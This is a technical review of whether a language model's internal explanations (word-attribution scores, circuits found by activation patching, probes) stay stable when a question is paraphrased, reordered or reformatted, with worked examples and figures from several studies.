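# Internal explanations of a language model's answer when the question is reworded

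## What is explained, what is reworded, and how agreement is measured

A language model is a neural network that takes in a text and computes, for every word in its vocabulary, how likely that word is to come next. Interpretability researchers try to explain these predictions by examining the numbers the network computes on the way to its answer. They normally build such an internal explanation from one prompt, or from many prompts with the same pattern. The explanation may not hold when the question is reworded, and a growing number of experiments test whether it does.

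*Explanation Multiplicity* (Mahale, 2026) considers the European Union's AI Act, which requires providers of high-risk systems to document the general logic of those systems. An explanation of a model's inner workings is an obvious candidate for this documentation. But customers phrase the same request in many ways, and if the explanation changes with the phrasing while the answer stays the same, it is unclear what the provider has documented.

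A rewording is any change to the input that keeps its meaning and correct answer, such as a paraphrase, a reordering or a change of format.

### Three explanations of one answer

GPT-2 small completes the prompt "Mary and John went to the store. John gave the milk to" with "Mary". OpenAI released the model in 2019, and it is small enough to examine almost exhaustively. Researchers call the task of completing sentences with this pattern indirect object identification (IOI), and it has become a standard test case.

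One way to explain the answer is to give every input word an attribution score, a number saying how much that word contributed. Here "Mary" and the second "John" should score high and "milk" low. A common recipe, which Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024) set out in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, compares the prompt with a baseline sentence:

score of word t = (z_t − z′_t) · ∇_t M

Here z_t is the list of numbers the model uses to represent the word, and z′_t is the list for the word in the same position in the baseline. M measures the answer, for instance as the model's score for "Mary" minus its score for "John". The gradient ∇_t M is the rate at which M changes as the word's numbers change. A word scores high if its numbers differ from the baseline's in a direction that strongly affects the answer.

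A circuit locates the influence in the network instead of the text. Nearly all current language models are transformers, which split the text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turn each into a list of numbers. That list starts a running sum called the residual stream, and a stack of layers then adds to it. Each layer has several attention heads, which carry information from earlier positions in the text to later ones, and an MLP (multi-layer perceptron), which transforms the information at a single position. Each component takes its input from the running sum and adds its output back to it (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026, *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*). A component can therefore use the output of any earlier component, and each such connection is called an edge. GPT-2 small has 144 attention heads, 12 MLPs and 32,491 edges. A circuit is a small subset of these edges, often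 a few hundred, that reproduces the behaviour being studied.

A probe is a simple classifier trained on the model's activations, the numbers its components produce. For example, a researcher could collect the activations at the last word of several thousand IOI sentences, label each sentence by whether the recipient's name came first or second, and train the classifier to predict the label from the activations. If it succeeds on new sentences, the activations carry that information. The model may still not use it, which is a general weakness of probes. Many studies train probes to predict whether the statement the model has just processed is true or false.

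### Activation patching and its fast approximations

To learn which components belong in a circuit, researchers intervene on them. The basic intervention, activation patching, takes three runs of the model.

1. In the clean run, the model processes the original prompt, and the researcher stores the activity of every component.
2. In the corrupted run, it processes a near-copy that lacks the decisive information. For IOI, Hanna and colleagues replace the second "John" with a third name such as "Sally", which leaves "Mary" and "John" about equally likely.
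3. In the patched run, it processes the corrupted prompt again, but the researcher overwrites one component's activity with the stored clean value and lets the rest of the computation proceed.

If the preference for "Mary" returns, the component carried information that affects the answer. *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026), a study of how models count letters, calculates the share of the effect restored as (patched − corrupted) / (clean − corrupted). If the clean run favours "Mary" by 3 points, the corrupted run by 0 and the patched run by 1.2, the patch has restored 40% of the preference.

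Patching can also copy activations from the corrupted run into the clean one, which can give different results. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) describes two simple cases. If the answer depends on both components A and B, restoring A alone does not recover the answer, but breaking A alone destroys it. If either component is enough, restoring A recovers the answer and breaking A does no harm. A fair comparison of two phrasings therefore has to patch in the same direction for both.

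Their guide also warns that patching finds only the components that handle the difference between the clean and corrupted prompts. For example, patching between a sentence about the Colosseum and one about the Louvre shows where the model handles the landmark, while patching between an English and an Italian sentence about the Colosseum shows where it represents the language. By the same logic, a researcher who rewords the clean prompt has to reword the corrupted one too, or the results will reflect the change of phrasing as well as the change of name.

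Exact patching is slow. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, put the cost at two runs per edge per prompt, which for GPT-2 small and a thousand prompts comes to about 65 million runs. Edge attribution patching (EAP) replaces them with an estimate. For the edge from component u to component v it computes

(z′_u − z_u) · ∇_v L

where z_u and z′_u are u's outputs on the clean and the corrupted prompt, and ∇_v L is the rate at which the loss L (here simply −M) changes with v's input. This is the word-score recipe again, applied to an edge inside the network. Two forward passes and one backward pass yield the scores of all edges at once, and the researcher keeps the highest-scoring ones as the circuit.

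EAP's scores are rough estimates of real patching effects. Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023) introduced the method in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*. They compared its scores with the real effects on one task, completing Python documentation, and found an R² of only 0.27, which means the scores accounted for about a quarter of the variation in those effects. EAP still recovered circuits that humans had found by hand about as well as a much slower method did.

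One cause of error is a flat spot. If the loss happens not to change near the clean activation, the gradient there is zero and EAP scores the edge as irrelevant, even when replacing the activation outright would change the answer. Hanna and colleagues therefore borrowed a technique called integrated gradients. Their variant, EAP-IG, blends the corrupted and the clean input in several steps, takes the gradient at each step and uses the average:

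(z′_u − z_u) · (1/m) Σ ∇_v L(z′ + (k/m)(z − z′)), for k = 1 to m

where z and z′ are now the embeddings of the whole clean and corrupted prompts. Five steps were enough. Across six tasks the EAP-IG scores correlated with true patching effects at above 0.8, and always more closely than the EAP scores did.

Whichever method selects the edges, the resulting circuit has to pass a test of its own. The researcher runs the model on clean prompts, replaces the activity on every edge outside the circuit with its corrupted value, and measures how much of the behaviour survives. Circuit faithfulness is

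(m − b′) / (b − b′)

with m now standing for the circuit's performance, b for the whole model's performance on clean prompts and b′ for its performance on corrupted ones. With the whole model at 3 points on clean prompts and 0 on corrupted ones, a circuit that reaches 2.55 has a faithfulness of 0.85. Hanna and colleagues aimed for at least that much from 1–2% of the edges.

### Paraphrase, reordering and change of format

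Paraphrases vary in how much they change the question. *perturber* (2026), a service that generates altered prompts, distinguishes lexical paraphrase (new vocabulary, same structure), syntactic paraphrase (same vocabulary, new structure, such as a different clause order) and free paraphrase, which may change both. In most experiments another language model writes the paraphrases, and it makes mistakes. Navarro Carranza (2025), in *LLMs Show Surface-Form Brittleness Under Paraphrase Stress Tests*, checked some by hand and found rewrites that added or dropped information despite automatic cleaning.

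Among recent studies, *Same Question, Different Answers* (Faghih, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) has the most careful screening. The team discarded candidate rewordings that shared 80% or more of their words with the original, used a language model to check whether each remaining one requested exactly the same information, and then used a separate classifier to confirm that each version implied the other. Human annotators reviewed about 1,250 of the pairs and agreed in 92–98% of cases that the two questions asked the same thing. Even with this screening, a few pairs in a hundred may differ in meaning, so an effect of that size proves little.

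Reordering the words in a question can change the correct answer. In the IOI prompt, changing "Mary and John" to "John and Mary" leaves the answer as "Mary". Swapping the names in the second sentence as well, so that Mary gives the milk, changes the correct answer to "John". Similarly, 27 + 35 equals 35 + 27, but swapping two different numbers in a subtraction changes the result.

A change of format may affect the question or the requested answer. *Fragile Reasoning* (2026) rewrites "$5" as "5 dollars" in school mathematics problems, which seems harmless. It also counts new character names as meaning-preserving, but these alter what the text is about, even though the arithmetic stays the same. Changing names is closer to filling a template (a sentence with slots for different names or numbers) than to rewording. When the format of the requested answer changes, it can be hard to tell whether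 two replies agree. In *Judge Circuits Explain Format-Induced Inconsistency in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Feldhus, Baeumel and colleagues (2026) asked the model Gemma-3-12B about two matching descriptions of a boy jumping into a lake. It rated their similarity at 3 out of 5, and answered "No" when the choice was between similar and dissimilar. They treat this as an inconsistency, but a rating in the middle of the scale fits either verdict, so the two replies conflict only if a 3 counts as "similar".

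### When an explanation should stay and when it should move

An explanation can change when the question is reworded without being faulty. Let E(x) be the explanation of input x, and T a rewording. The explanation is invariant if E(T(x)) = E(x), meaning that the rewording doesn't change it. It is equivariant if E(T(x)) = T(E(x)), meaning that it changes in the same way as the input. Jonathan Crabbé and Mihaela van der Schaar have devised numerical scores for both properties.

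Suppose that in "27 + 35 =" the number 27 has an attribution score of 0.6 and 35 has a score of 0.3. After the swap to "35 + 27 =", each number should keep its score, so the list of scores should read 0.3, 0.6. If the list still reads 0.6, 0.3, the scores depend on position instead. That could be an error in the method, but the model could also treat its first addend differently from its second.

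How the swap should affect a circuit depends on how the researcher defines an edge. If an edge joins two components regardless of word position, the circuit should stay the same. If it joins a component at one word to a component at another, some edges should move with the words. A probe for whether "27 + 35 = 62" is true should give the same reading after the swap. A probe for whether the first number is odd should also give the same reading here, because both numbers are odd, but its reading should change when 27 + 36 is swapped. Word scores are harder to compare across a paraphrase, because someone must first match the words, such as "shop" with "store".

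### Checking the answer first

Measuring agreement between explanations assumes that the model gives the same answer to both versions of the question. If it answers "Mary" to one and "John" to the other, it has computed something different, and accurate explanations should differ too. Models quite often change their answers when a question is reworded.

Navarro Carranza tested two open models of about 7 billion parameters on ARC, a set of multiple-choice school science questions, rewording only the question and keeping the options fixed. Accuracy fell by 0.06 to 0.10. On the easier questions, Mistral-7B dropped from 0.84 to 0.74 and Qwen2.5-7B from 0.90 to 0.84. With about 300 questions per set, the smaller drops mean about 18 fewer correct answers, and flawed paraphrases may account for some of those. *perturber* gives an example of a model changing its answer after the question was reworded.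 The model abandoned the correct option, that water changes to a gas as it boils, for the option that liquid water holds its shape.

The net figure also understates how many answers change, because some wrong answers become right. Faghih and colleagues measured this on 13 models and four sets of factual and mathematical questions. Average accuracy mostly changed by 0 to 5 percentage points, but for up to 23% of questions the grade of the original answer differed from the most common grade across the paraphrases. For Qwen3-1.7B on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite popular misconceptions, accuracy by majority vote did not change, although 23% of the questions changed grade. (On the factual sets the grades include "not attempted", so some of these changes are between a wrong answer and no answer.) Grades changed less often for larger models and for models that reasoned at length before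 answering. GPT-4.1's grade changed on 3% of the school mathematics problems and on 14% of the questions in SimpleQA, a test of obscure facts.

A measure that needs no answer key comes from Flouro and Chadwick (2026), in *Hallucinations Live in Variance*. They write k paraphrases of a prompt, let the model answer each without any randomness, and compute

PC@k = (size of the largest group of identical answers) / k

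If six of ten answers coincide, the paraphrase consistency is 0.6. The reported average for Qwen3-0.6B is 23.8%. A separate measurement, with ten paraphrases of each of 50 prompts, gave 29.6% on arithmetic and 44.0% on facts. These numbers are low, but the model is very small, and some of the answers differ only in form. The work comes from a company that develops model compression and presents it as the remedy. Consistent answers can still be wrong. In one of the work's examples, the compressed model scored 0.6 when asked for the largest planet because it answered "the sun" six times.

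Stronger models change their answers less often when a question is reworded, though the evidence is uneven. *Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) took the most damaging of three kinds of paraphrase on each of six multiple-choice tests and found an average net loss of 0.38 points for Claude Opus 4.5 and 5.66 for GPT-5 with minimal reasoning. *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?* (2026) found that GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and three other models kept their verdict on nine or ten of ten reworded moral dilemmas, but ten dilemmas are too few to distinguish 90% agreement from 75%. In *Global Automation Atlas* (2026), Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite sorted 1,000 work tasks by whether AI could affect them and kept 84–89% of its labels when the instructions were reworded. In *What Language Adds, and at What Cost* (2026), models that read pathology slides changed 8–23% of their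 answers under paraphrase, with no detectable loss of accuracy.

Researchers who work with circuits and probes need access to a model's internals, so they mostly use small open models, which change their answers most often when a question is reworded. For a sound comparison, they should keep only the prompts where both wordings get the same answer and report how many they discarded. They should also compare how strongly the model prefers that answer, since the preference can shrink from 3 points to 0.2 without changing the answer.

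### Overlap, chance and the split-half ceiling

The usual measure of agreement between two circuits, one from each wording, is the Jaccard overlap, which is the number of edges they share divided by the number that appear in either. Two circuits of 100 edges that share 80 contain 120 different edges in total, so they score 80/120 = 0.67, even though each shares 80% of its edges with the other.

| Edges shared by two 100-edge circuits | Jaccard overlap |
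|---|---|
| 50 | 0.33 |
| 67 | 0.50 |
| 80 | 0.67 |
| 89 | 0.80 |
| 95 | 0.90 |

Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable across resamples of the data if the average overlap is at least 0.8. For circuits of this size, that means about 89 shared edges in 100.

Differences in circuit size lower the score further. A 50-edge circuit that lies inside a 200-edge one scores 50/200 = 0.25. Some studies therefore also report containment, the share of the smaller circuit that the larger one includes, which is 1 in this example. *Circuit Condensation* (2026) compares IOI circuits from training runs with different random seeds and reports a median Jaccard overlap of 0.53 and a median containment of 0.93, so the smaller circuits lay mostly inside the larger ones.

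Two random sets of k edges from a network with |E| edges share k²/|E| edges on average, so the overlap expected by chance is about k/(2|E| − k). For 100 edges in GPT-2 small that is 100/64,882, or 0.0015; for 200 edges it is 0.0031. Almost any real pair of circuits overlaps more than this, so an overlap "far above chance" is weak evidence of agreement. Chance overlap also depends on the pool of candidates. Two random draws of ten items from a pool of twelve have an average overlap of about 0.7. *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared* (2026) reports repeated extractions that overlapped at 0.78–0.80, only slightly above the 0.75–0.77 for random draws from the same candidates.

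Circuits vary with the sample of prompts, so two circuits for the same task seldom overlap completely even when the wording stays the same. Comparisons across wordings have to allow for this variation. Feldhus and colleagues measured it in five open models that grade texts. They randomly split the prompts for each task into two halves, found the top 100 edges on each half separately, computed the overlap and repeated the procedure ten times. The highest and lowest overlaps in the study were both for star ratings of Yelp reviews, at 77.5% for Qwen2.5-14B and 22.4% for Gemma-3-12B. Random edges gave 0.5–6.8%. An overlap of 40% between two wordings would therefore be a large drop for the Qwen model but no evidence of a wording effect for the Gemma model.

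Split-half overlap is only an approximate ceiling, and overlap between wordings can exceed it for two reasons. First, each half contains only half the prompts, and results are more stable with more data. Gemma's overlap rose from 22.4% to 46.5% when 500 prompt pairs were used instead of 145. Second, a reworded set usually keeps the same items as the original, whereas the two halves contain different ones. The search settings also have to stay fixed. When Mahale varied them across published defaults on a single task, the median overlap between pairs of circuits was 4%.

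Overlap scores count shared edges but do not measure what those edges do. Hanna and colleagues compared the circuit for naming the country of a given capital with the circuit for naming the category of a given thing, such as gems for diamonds. The two circuits had a Jaccard overlap of 0.58, measured on components. The category circuit reached a faithfulness of 0.61 on the capitals task, while the capitals circuit reached 0.2 on the category task. A single overlap score cannot reflect that difference because it is the same in both directions. Detecting it requires a transfer test, in which the researcher runs the circuit from one set of prompts on the other set and measures how much of the model's behaviour it reproduces.

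## Word-importance scores when a synonym or a phrase is replaced

Most tests of attribution scores under rewording use text classifiers, which sort texts into a few categories, such as positive and negative film reviews. Four ways of scoring the words are common.

### Four ways to score a word

In an invented example, a classifier gives the review "dull, tedious film" a score of 0.9 for being negative. Deleting either adjective alone lowers the score to 0.8, deleting both lowers it to 0.1, and deleting "film" doesn't change it.

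A gradient score uses the gradient alone, without a baseline. A word's embedding (its list of numbers) has hundreds of entries, each with its own slope, and the method has to combine them. Ivankay, Girardi and colleagues (2022), in *Fooling Explanations in Text Classifiers*, add up the absolute values, while Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Locally Aggregated Feature Attribution on Natural Language Model Understanding*, add up the squares. To keep the example small, let d and t be the strengths of "dull" and "tedious", from 0 (absent) to 1 (present), and let the output be

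f = 0.1 + 0.7d + 0.7t − 0.6dt

The slope for "dull" is 0.7 − 0.6t, which equals 0.1 for the full review, and the slope for "tedious" is also 0.1. Both scores are low because either adjective is nearly enough on its own.

Integrated gradients, the technique behind EAP-IG, score a word by taking the average slope between a baseline without the words and the full review, and multiplying it by the distance between the two. In the example, the slope falls from 0.7 to 0.1, so each adjective scores 0.4. The scores add up to 0.8, exactly the difference between the outputs for the review and the baseline.

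SHAP, which Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee introduced in 2017, deletes words instead of weakening them. A word's score is the average amount it adds to the output, over all possible orders of putting the words back. "Dull" adds 0.7 if it is put back before "tedious" and 0.1 if it is put back after, so it again scores 0.4. A text of 30 words has more than a billion subsets, so the software tries only a few thousand.

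LIME, which Marco Tulio Ribeiro and colleagues introduced in 2016, also deletes words. It makes many copies of the text with random words missing, records the classifier's output for each copy, and fits a simple model that predicts the output from the words that remain. The simple model's coefficients are the scores. The same text can therefore get different scores depending on which copies are sampled. If every combination of the two adjectives appears equally often, both score 0.4. If the sample contains only the full review, the copy without "dull" and the copy without either adjective, "dull" scores 0.1 and "tedious" scores 0.7.

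### Attacks that keep the answer and change the explanation

Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2017), in *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile*, introduced attacks on explanations and tested them on 512 photographs that a network classified correctly. Over 300 steps, their program changed the pixels, each within a fixed limit, in whatever direction most altered the map of important pixels. It then kept the version whose map had changed most while the network's label stayed the same. They compared the maps by Spearman rank correlation, which is 1 for the same order of importance and 0 for unrelated orders, and by how many of the 1,000 most important pixels stayed in the top 1,000. With a limit of 8 brightness levels, even random noise left less than 30% of those pixels in the top 1,000 on average, and the attacks changed the maps far more. Integrated gradients were the hardest of the three tested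 methods to attack.

A word can only be replaced with another word, so Sinha, Chen and colleagues (2021) searched among synonyms in *Perturbing Inputs for Fragile Interpretations in Deep Natural Language Processing*. Their program ranks the words by how much the prediction changes when it deletes each one. Starting with the most important word, it tries up to 50 replacements for each, drawn from a set of word vectors designed to place synonyms close together. A replacement must be the same part of speech, keep the classifier's label the same, and produce a sentence that a separate model scores as similar to the original. From the replacements that pass, the program keeps the one whose explanation differs most from the original explanation.

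The team tested this on sentences from film reviews with DistilBERT, a small classifier. When the program had replaced fewer than 10% of the words, the rank correlation between old and new scores averaged 0.65 for integrated gradients and 0.64 for LIME. When it had replaced 40–50%, the averages were 0.31 and 0.23. The rewordings didn't always preserve the meaning. One sequence of replacements turned "a sometimes tedious film" into "a occasionally exasperating flick", but a tedious film isn't necessarily exasperating. The classifier still labelled the sentence negative, but its confidence fell from 0.98 to 0.57, so its evidence for the label had changed.

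Ivankay and colleagues ran a similar search on five datasets and six types of classifier. Their program starts with the words whose removal most changes the explanation, rather than the prediction, and tries 15 synonyms for each. They measured agreement by the Pearson correlation of the scores, which reflects their sizes as well as their order. The attack lowered the correlation for every model and method they tried, and texts altered to attack one classifier also disturbed the explanations of others. In a news item about Romania offering the United States a military base, the correlation fell to −0.07 while the classifier's confidence fell only from 0.99 to 0.97. But some of the measured change is a response to a change of meaning, because one replacement in that item turned "Rumsfeld" into "Clinton", and the program's most frequent replacements included "goldman" for "reuters", "tar" for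 "oil" and "cinematographic" for "movie".

Burger, Chen and Le (2023), in *Are Your Explanations Reliable?*, found two further problems in the earlier LIME experiments. First, Sinha's team had used only 500 random copies per text, too few for stable scores. Even with thousands of copies, the explanations varied with the number used. Explanations from other sample sizes were on average 72–84% similar to those from LIME's default of 5,000, depending on the dataset. Second, the earlier attack could replace the top-scoring words themselves, and removing the word an explanation ranks first necessarily changes the explanation.

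The program XAIFooler leaves the most important words unchanged and replaces less important ones, up to 10% of the text or three words in short texts. It guides its search with rank-biased overlap, a measure of agreement between two ranked lists that gives the top places the most weight. In one patient's description of symptoms, it changed "gets worse" to "becomes worse" and "regularly" to "consistently". The predicted diagnosis stayed the same, but "joint" in "joint pain" dropped from third to eleventh in importance.

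### Chosen synonyms and random ones

An attack finds the worst rewording in a large set, which a user would rarely use by chance. Sinha's and Burger's teams also replaced words with randomly chosen neighbours. As a third comparison, Burger's team ran LIME again on the unchanged text. The table gives their results for DistilBERT. Integrated gradients involve no random sampling, so a second run on the same text gives the same scores.

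| Experiment | Measure | Same text, second run | Random replacement | Chosen replacement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sinha and colleagues, integrated gradients, under 10% of words | Rank correlation | 1 | 0.80 | 0.65 |
| The same, 40–50% of words | Rank correlation | 1 | 0.47 | 0.31 |
| Burger and colleagues, LIME, film reviews of about 230 words | Share of top 5 words kept | 0.83 | 0.84 | 0.75 |
| The same, symptom descriptions of about 29 words | Share of top 3 kept | 0.88 | 0.85 | 0.73 |
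| The same, sentences of about 11 words | Share of top 2 kept | 0.89 | 0.72 | 0.71 |

For integrated gradients, random replacements account for more than half of the drop. For LIME on long reviews, they have no visible effect with DistilBERT, since the explanation keeps as many of its top words after random replacements as it does when LIME is run twice on the same text. With the other two classifiers, the difference is 3 and 4 points. On the short sentences, where three replaced words are more than a quarter of the text, it is 12 to 17 points.

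The choice of measure matters too. Sinha's team also calculated the share of words in the more important half of a sentence that stayed in that half. With 40–50% of words replaced, this share was 0.60 after the attack and 0.62 after random replacement. Two halves picked at random would share 0.50 of their words on average, so by this measure little agreement remained in either case.

Random replacement differs from ordinary paraphrase, though. It raised the perplexity of the short sentences, a measure of how unlikely a language model finds the text, from 167 to 618. A person rewording a question would normally produce something more fluent, but would also change the sentence structure, which none of these programs do. The experiments therefore give a fair idea of how sensitive the scores are to clumsy synonyms, but are weaker evidence about natural rewording.

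### Measurements with large language models

The classifiers in these experiments are small by current standards. *Explaining Large Language Models with gSMILE* (2025) tests larger models by adding one trivial token to the end of a prompt, scoring the words again, and computing the Jaccard overlap between the two sets of essential words. The average over ten prompts was 0.62 for gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct, 0.45 for the 70-billion-parameter LLaMA 3.1 and 0.44 for Claude 2.1. These models are old, ten prompts are too few to rank them, and an added token is a much smaller change than a paraphrase. It is also unclear how closely two runs on the same prompt would agree, and the LIME results suggest that variation between runs could account for much of the difference between the two sets.

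*Beyond Unsafe Detection* (Subramanian, Islam and Khan, September 2026) studies conversations in which a user leads a model into an unsafe answer over several turns. A system called MTAG-Probe identifies which of the user's turns, and which words in them, contributed to that answer. When the researchers paraphrased the user's turns, the system's F1 score (a combination of precision and recall, here in percent) fell from 61.9 to 46.9 for turns, but only from 91.4 to 88.0 for stretches of text within turns.

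MTAG-Probe predicts the evidence by processing the text of the conversation with ModernBERT, a separate language model. It does not use the activations of the model that gave the unsafe answer, so despite its name it is not a probe in the sense used here. To determine the correct evidence, the researchers replaced a turn or phrase with something neutral, replayed the conversation, and labelled the replaced text as evidence if the answer became clearly safer. The F1 scores measure agreement with these labels, not agreement between two explanations. If a different turn misled the model in the paraphrased conversation, MTAG-Probe could identify the right turn and still get a lower score.

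The two F1 scores also have different baselines. A version of the system that was not trained to locate evidence scored 6.8 for turns and 58.3 for stretches of text. Paraphrasing reduced the full system's advantage over that version by about 27% for turns and about 10% for stretches. Turns were still affected more, but the difference is smaller than in the raw scores.

### Changes in the model and errors in the method

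An explanation can change because the method made an error or because the model treats the new wording differently. Ghorbani and colleagues argued that their attacks had exposed the model. A gradient map describes how sensitive the network is at one particular input, and it does so correctly before and after the attack. The maps differ because the sensitivity differs. For a small change δ to the input x,

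∇S(x + δ) − ∇S(x) ≈ Hδ

where S is the output and the matrix H records how each slope changes as the inputs change. In a linear model H is zero, so the gradient scores never change. A deep network is strongly curved and has many inputs, so many tiny changes can add up to a large one. Ghorbani's team worked this out for a simple network, S = g(w·x), where the relative change in each score is (w·δ)g″/g′ and can grow with the number of inputs. But this factor is the same for every input, so the order of importance stays the same. A change in the order requires a more complicated network.

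The film review shows how a correct explanation can change. Suppose "dull" is replaced with "drab", and the classifier reacts less strongly to the new word. "Drab" alone gives an output of 0.5, where "dull" alone gave 0.8, but "drab, tedious film" still gets 0.9. SHAP now gives "tedious" 0.55 and "drab" 0.25, whereas the two adjectives previously scored 0.4 each. The label and the confidence are unchanged, and the calculation is exact, so the scores changed because the classifier now depends more on "tedious". The lopsided LIME scores from the small sample, by contrast, were an error of the method, and running LIME again with more copies would have exposed it.

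Repeated runs reveal only random error. *Identifying the Source of Vulnerability in Explanation Discrepancy* (2022) proposes also keeping the text fixed and slightly altering the classifier's output probabilities before the explanation method uses them. Any resulting change in the explanation cannot come from how the model processes different words. In the paper's illustration, "love" drops from first to third in importance when the text changes but stays first when only the probabilities change.

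A model with more stable predictions does not necessarily have more stable explanations. Sinha and colleagues tested a BERT classifier that they had trained to resist misleading synonyms. With fewer than 10% of words replaced, its rank correlation for integrated gradients was 0.73 after random replacement and 0.53 after the attack, lower than DistilBERT's 0.80 and 0.65. They didn't report results for the same classifier without the special training, so the comparison can't show that the training made the explanations less stable.

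Another test keeps the text fixed and changes the model. In *On the Lack of Robust Interpretability of Neural Text Classifiers*, Zafar, Donini and colleagues (2021) trained pairs of classifiers that differed only in the random starting values of the layers on top of the pretrained language model. The two classifiers gave the same answer on the vast majority of test texts, and the team compared explanations only for those texts. For each text, they listed the highest-scoring 25% of words from each classifier. Across four datasets and four pretrained models, the average Jaccard overlap between the two lists was 0.68 for plain gradients, 0.65 for SHAP and 0.56 for integrated gradients. An overlap of 0.56 means the two lists share about 72% of their words. Random lists would have an overlap of about 0.14.

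Zafar's team called such classifiers functionally equivalent and expected their explanations to match. But the two agree only on the labels of complete texts. SHAP also depends on the outputs for texts with words missing, and integrated gradients on the outputs for texts with weakened words. The classifiers may well differ on both. The team suggested that redundancy could be a cause. If several words in a review praise the film, one classifier can rely on some of them and the other on different ones. In that case both explanations may be right, but neither describes the only way to reach the answer.

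The team also compared each trained classifier with a copy that could no longer do the task because its top layers had been reset to random values. SHAP passed this test, with an overlap of only 0.29. For plain gradients the overlap was 0.69, as high as between the two working classifiers. This suggests that gradient scores depend little on what the top layers have learned, but it is weaker evidence against gradients than it may seem, because the copy kept all the other layers of the trained model. Still, a high overlap doesn't by itself show that a method is good, since scores that didn't depend on the model at all would never change.

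### Paraphrases without matching words

The attacks on text replace single words with single words, mostly because the two lists of scores are easy to compare when every word has a counterpart in the same position. Ivankay and colleagues ruled out insertions and deletions for this reason. Even single-word replacements complicate the comparison. Burger and colleagues point out that the replaced word cannot appear in the new list, and that the new list is one word shorter if the replacement already occurs elsewhere in the text. Models may also split a rare synonym into several tokens. Sinha's team merged these tokens and gave the word the score of its strongest token, because averaging diluted the scores when the tokens' scores had opposite signs.

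A word in the original question may have no counterpart in a real paraphrase. Suppose someone rewords "How many people live in Oslo?" as "What is Oslo's population?". In the first version, "Oslo" scores 0.4, "how" 0.05, "many" 0.15, "people" 0.2 and "live" 0.1. In the second, "Oslo's" scores 0.4 and "population" 0.5. The score for "Oslo" is the same in both, and the four words that "population" replaces also add up to 0.5, but "Oslo" drops from first place to second. A rank correlation or a list of top words would show a change even though the model may have treated both questions alike.

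One remedy is to match words by meaning. Zhang and colleagues did this to make a text's gradient scores less noisy by combining them with the scores of similar texts. The texts differed in length, so their scores could not be averaged position by position. The team gave each word a share of the scores of all the words in the other texts, with more weight for words whose embeddings resembled its own. The same procedure could also carry scores from a question to its paraphrase, but the result would depend on the embeddings, which often place opposites such as "good" and "bad" close together.

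Another remedy is to score larger units. Integrated-gradients and SHAP scores add up to a difference in output, so one can sum them over a phrase, such as "how many people live", or over a sentence. SHAP can also score sentences directly by deleting whole sentences instead of words. *More Than Words* (Zafar, Schmidt and colleagues, 2021) used this method to repeat the test with pairs of equivalent classifiers. The median overlap of the top 25% was 5 to 22 percentage points higher for sentences than for words on film reviews and medical abstracts, but 4 to 25 points lower on Wikipedia articles. For one classifier, the top sentences were identical in 53% of film reviews, and the top words were identical in none.

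Part of this advantage comes from comparing shorter lists. The top quarter of a 12-sentence review is three sentences, and two lists that short coincide much more easily than two lists of 60 words. Sentence scores also varied much less when the team ran SHAP several times on the same text, again for a simple reason. A text of 11 sentences has 2,048 subsets, and the team's settings allowed 2,070 trials, so SHAP could try them all instead of sampling at random. When the researchers scored sentences by adding up word scores instead of deleting whole sentences, the totals often varied more between runs than the word scores did.

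The study did not reword any texts, so it gives only indirect evidence for using sentence scores on paraphrased text. Sentence scores should suit long documents, where a reworded sentence can usually still be matched to the original. They explain almost nothing for a prompt of one or two sentences, such as the IOI prompt.

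## Circuits found again from paraphrased prompts

Circuits are easier to compare across paraphrases than word scores, because the network has the same edges for every prompt. A researcher can find one circuit from the original prompts and another from the paraphrases, then count the edges the two circuits share.

Two studies that compared circuits from reworded prompts seem to disagree. Méloux and colleagues found that circuits from paraphrased datasets overlapped by about 0.8 on average, well above the overlap between circuits from resamples of a single dataset. Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, found groups of sentence templates whose circuits shared almost no edges.

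### Circuits averaged over a dataset

Méloux and colleagues treat a circuit as a statistical estimate, much like the result of an opinion poll. They estimate the importance of each edge. For edge e and prompt x, this is the change in the model's performance M when the researcher corrupts that edge alone:

I_e(x) = M(x) − M(x with e corrupted)

The edge's score for the task is usually the average of I_e(x) over all prompts. An edge that contributes 2 points on half of the prompts and nothing on the rest gets a score of 1, although it never contributes exactly 1 point. The team found that even the exact importance of an edge varies widely from prompt to prompt, so some of the instability exists before any approximation. EAP-IG adds further errors. The final selection amplifies them because a slight change in score can move an edge across the cut-off.

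The experiments cover IOI, a greater-than task and subject-verb agreement. In the greater-than task, the model continues a sentence such as "The plan lasted from the year 1142 to the year 11", where a sensible completion is above 42. In subject-verb agreement, it has to prefer a singular verb after "The worker" and a plural one after "The workers". The models are GPT-2 small, Llama-3.2-1B and the version of the latter that Meta trained to follow instructions. For each circuit, the program took the 30 edges with the largest scores and added more, up to 2,000, until they connected the input to the output.

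The team varied the data by bootstrap resampling, by generating new datasets, and by paraphrasing the prompts. Bootstrap resampling draws prompts at random from the original dataset and allows repeats, so some prompts appear several times and others never. The table gives the Jaccard overlap and the circuit error, which is the share of prompts where the circuit's prediction differs from the full model's.

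| Data | Overlap, as reported | Overlap without agreement | Error, as reported | Error without agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bootstrap resamples | 0.561 | 0.43 | 0.440 | 0.38 |
| Fresh datasets | 0.790 | 0.75 | 0.300 | 0.16 |
| Paraphrased prompts | 0.799 | 0.80 | 0.150 | 0.15 |

The reported averages for bootstrap resamples and fresh datasets include the agreement task, but those for paraphrases do not. The team did not paraphrase that task's prompts, which came from a grammar-based generator. Excluding the task from all the averages, using the detailed results in the appendix, widens the gap in overlap between paraphrases and bootstrap resamples from 0.24 to 0.37. It also removes most of the difference in error between paraphrases and fresh datasets.

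The agreement task had raised the other two overlaps partly because GPT-2 small's circuit for it was a single edge. That edge must run straight from the input to the output because the search requires a connected path. Every resample gave the same edge, so the overlap was trivially 1.00.

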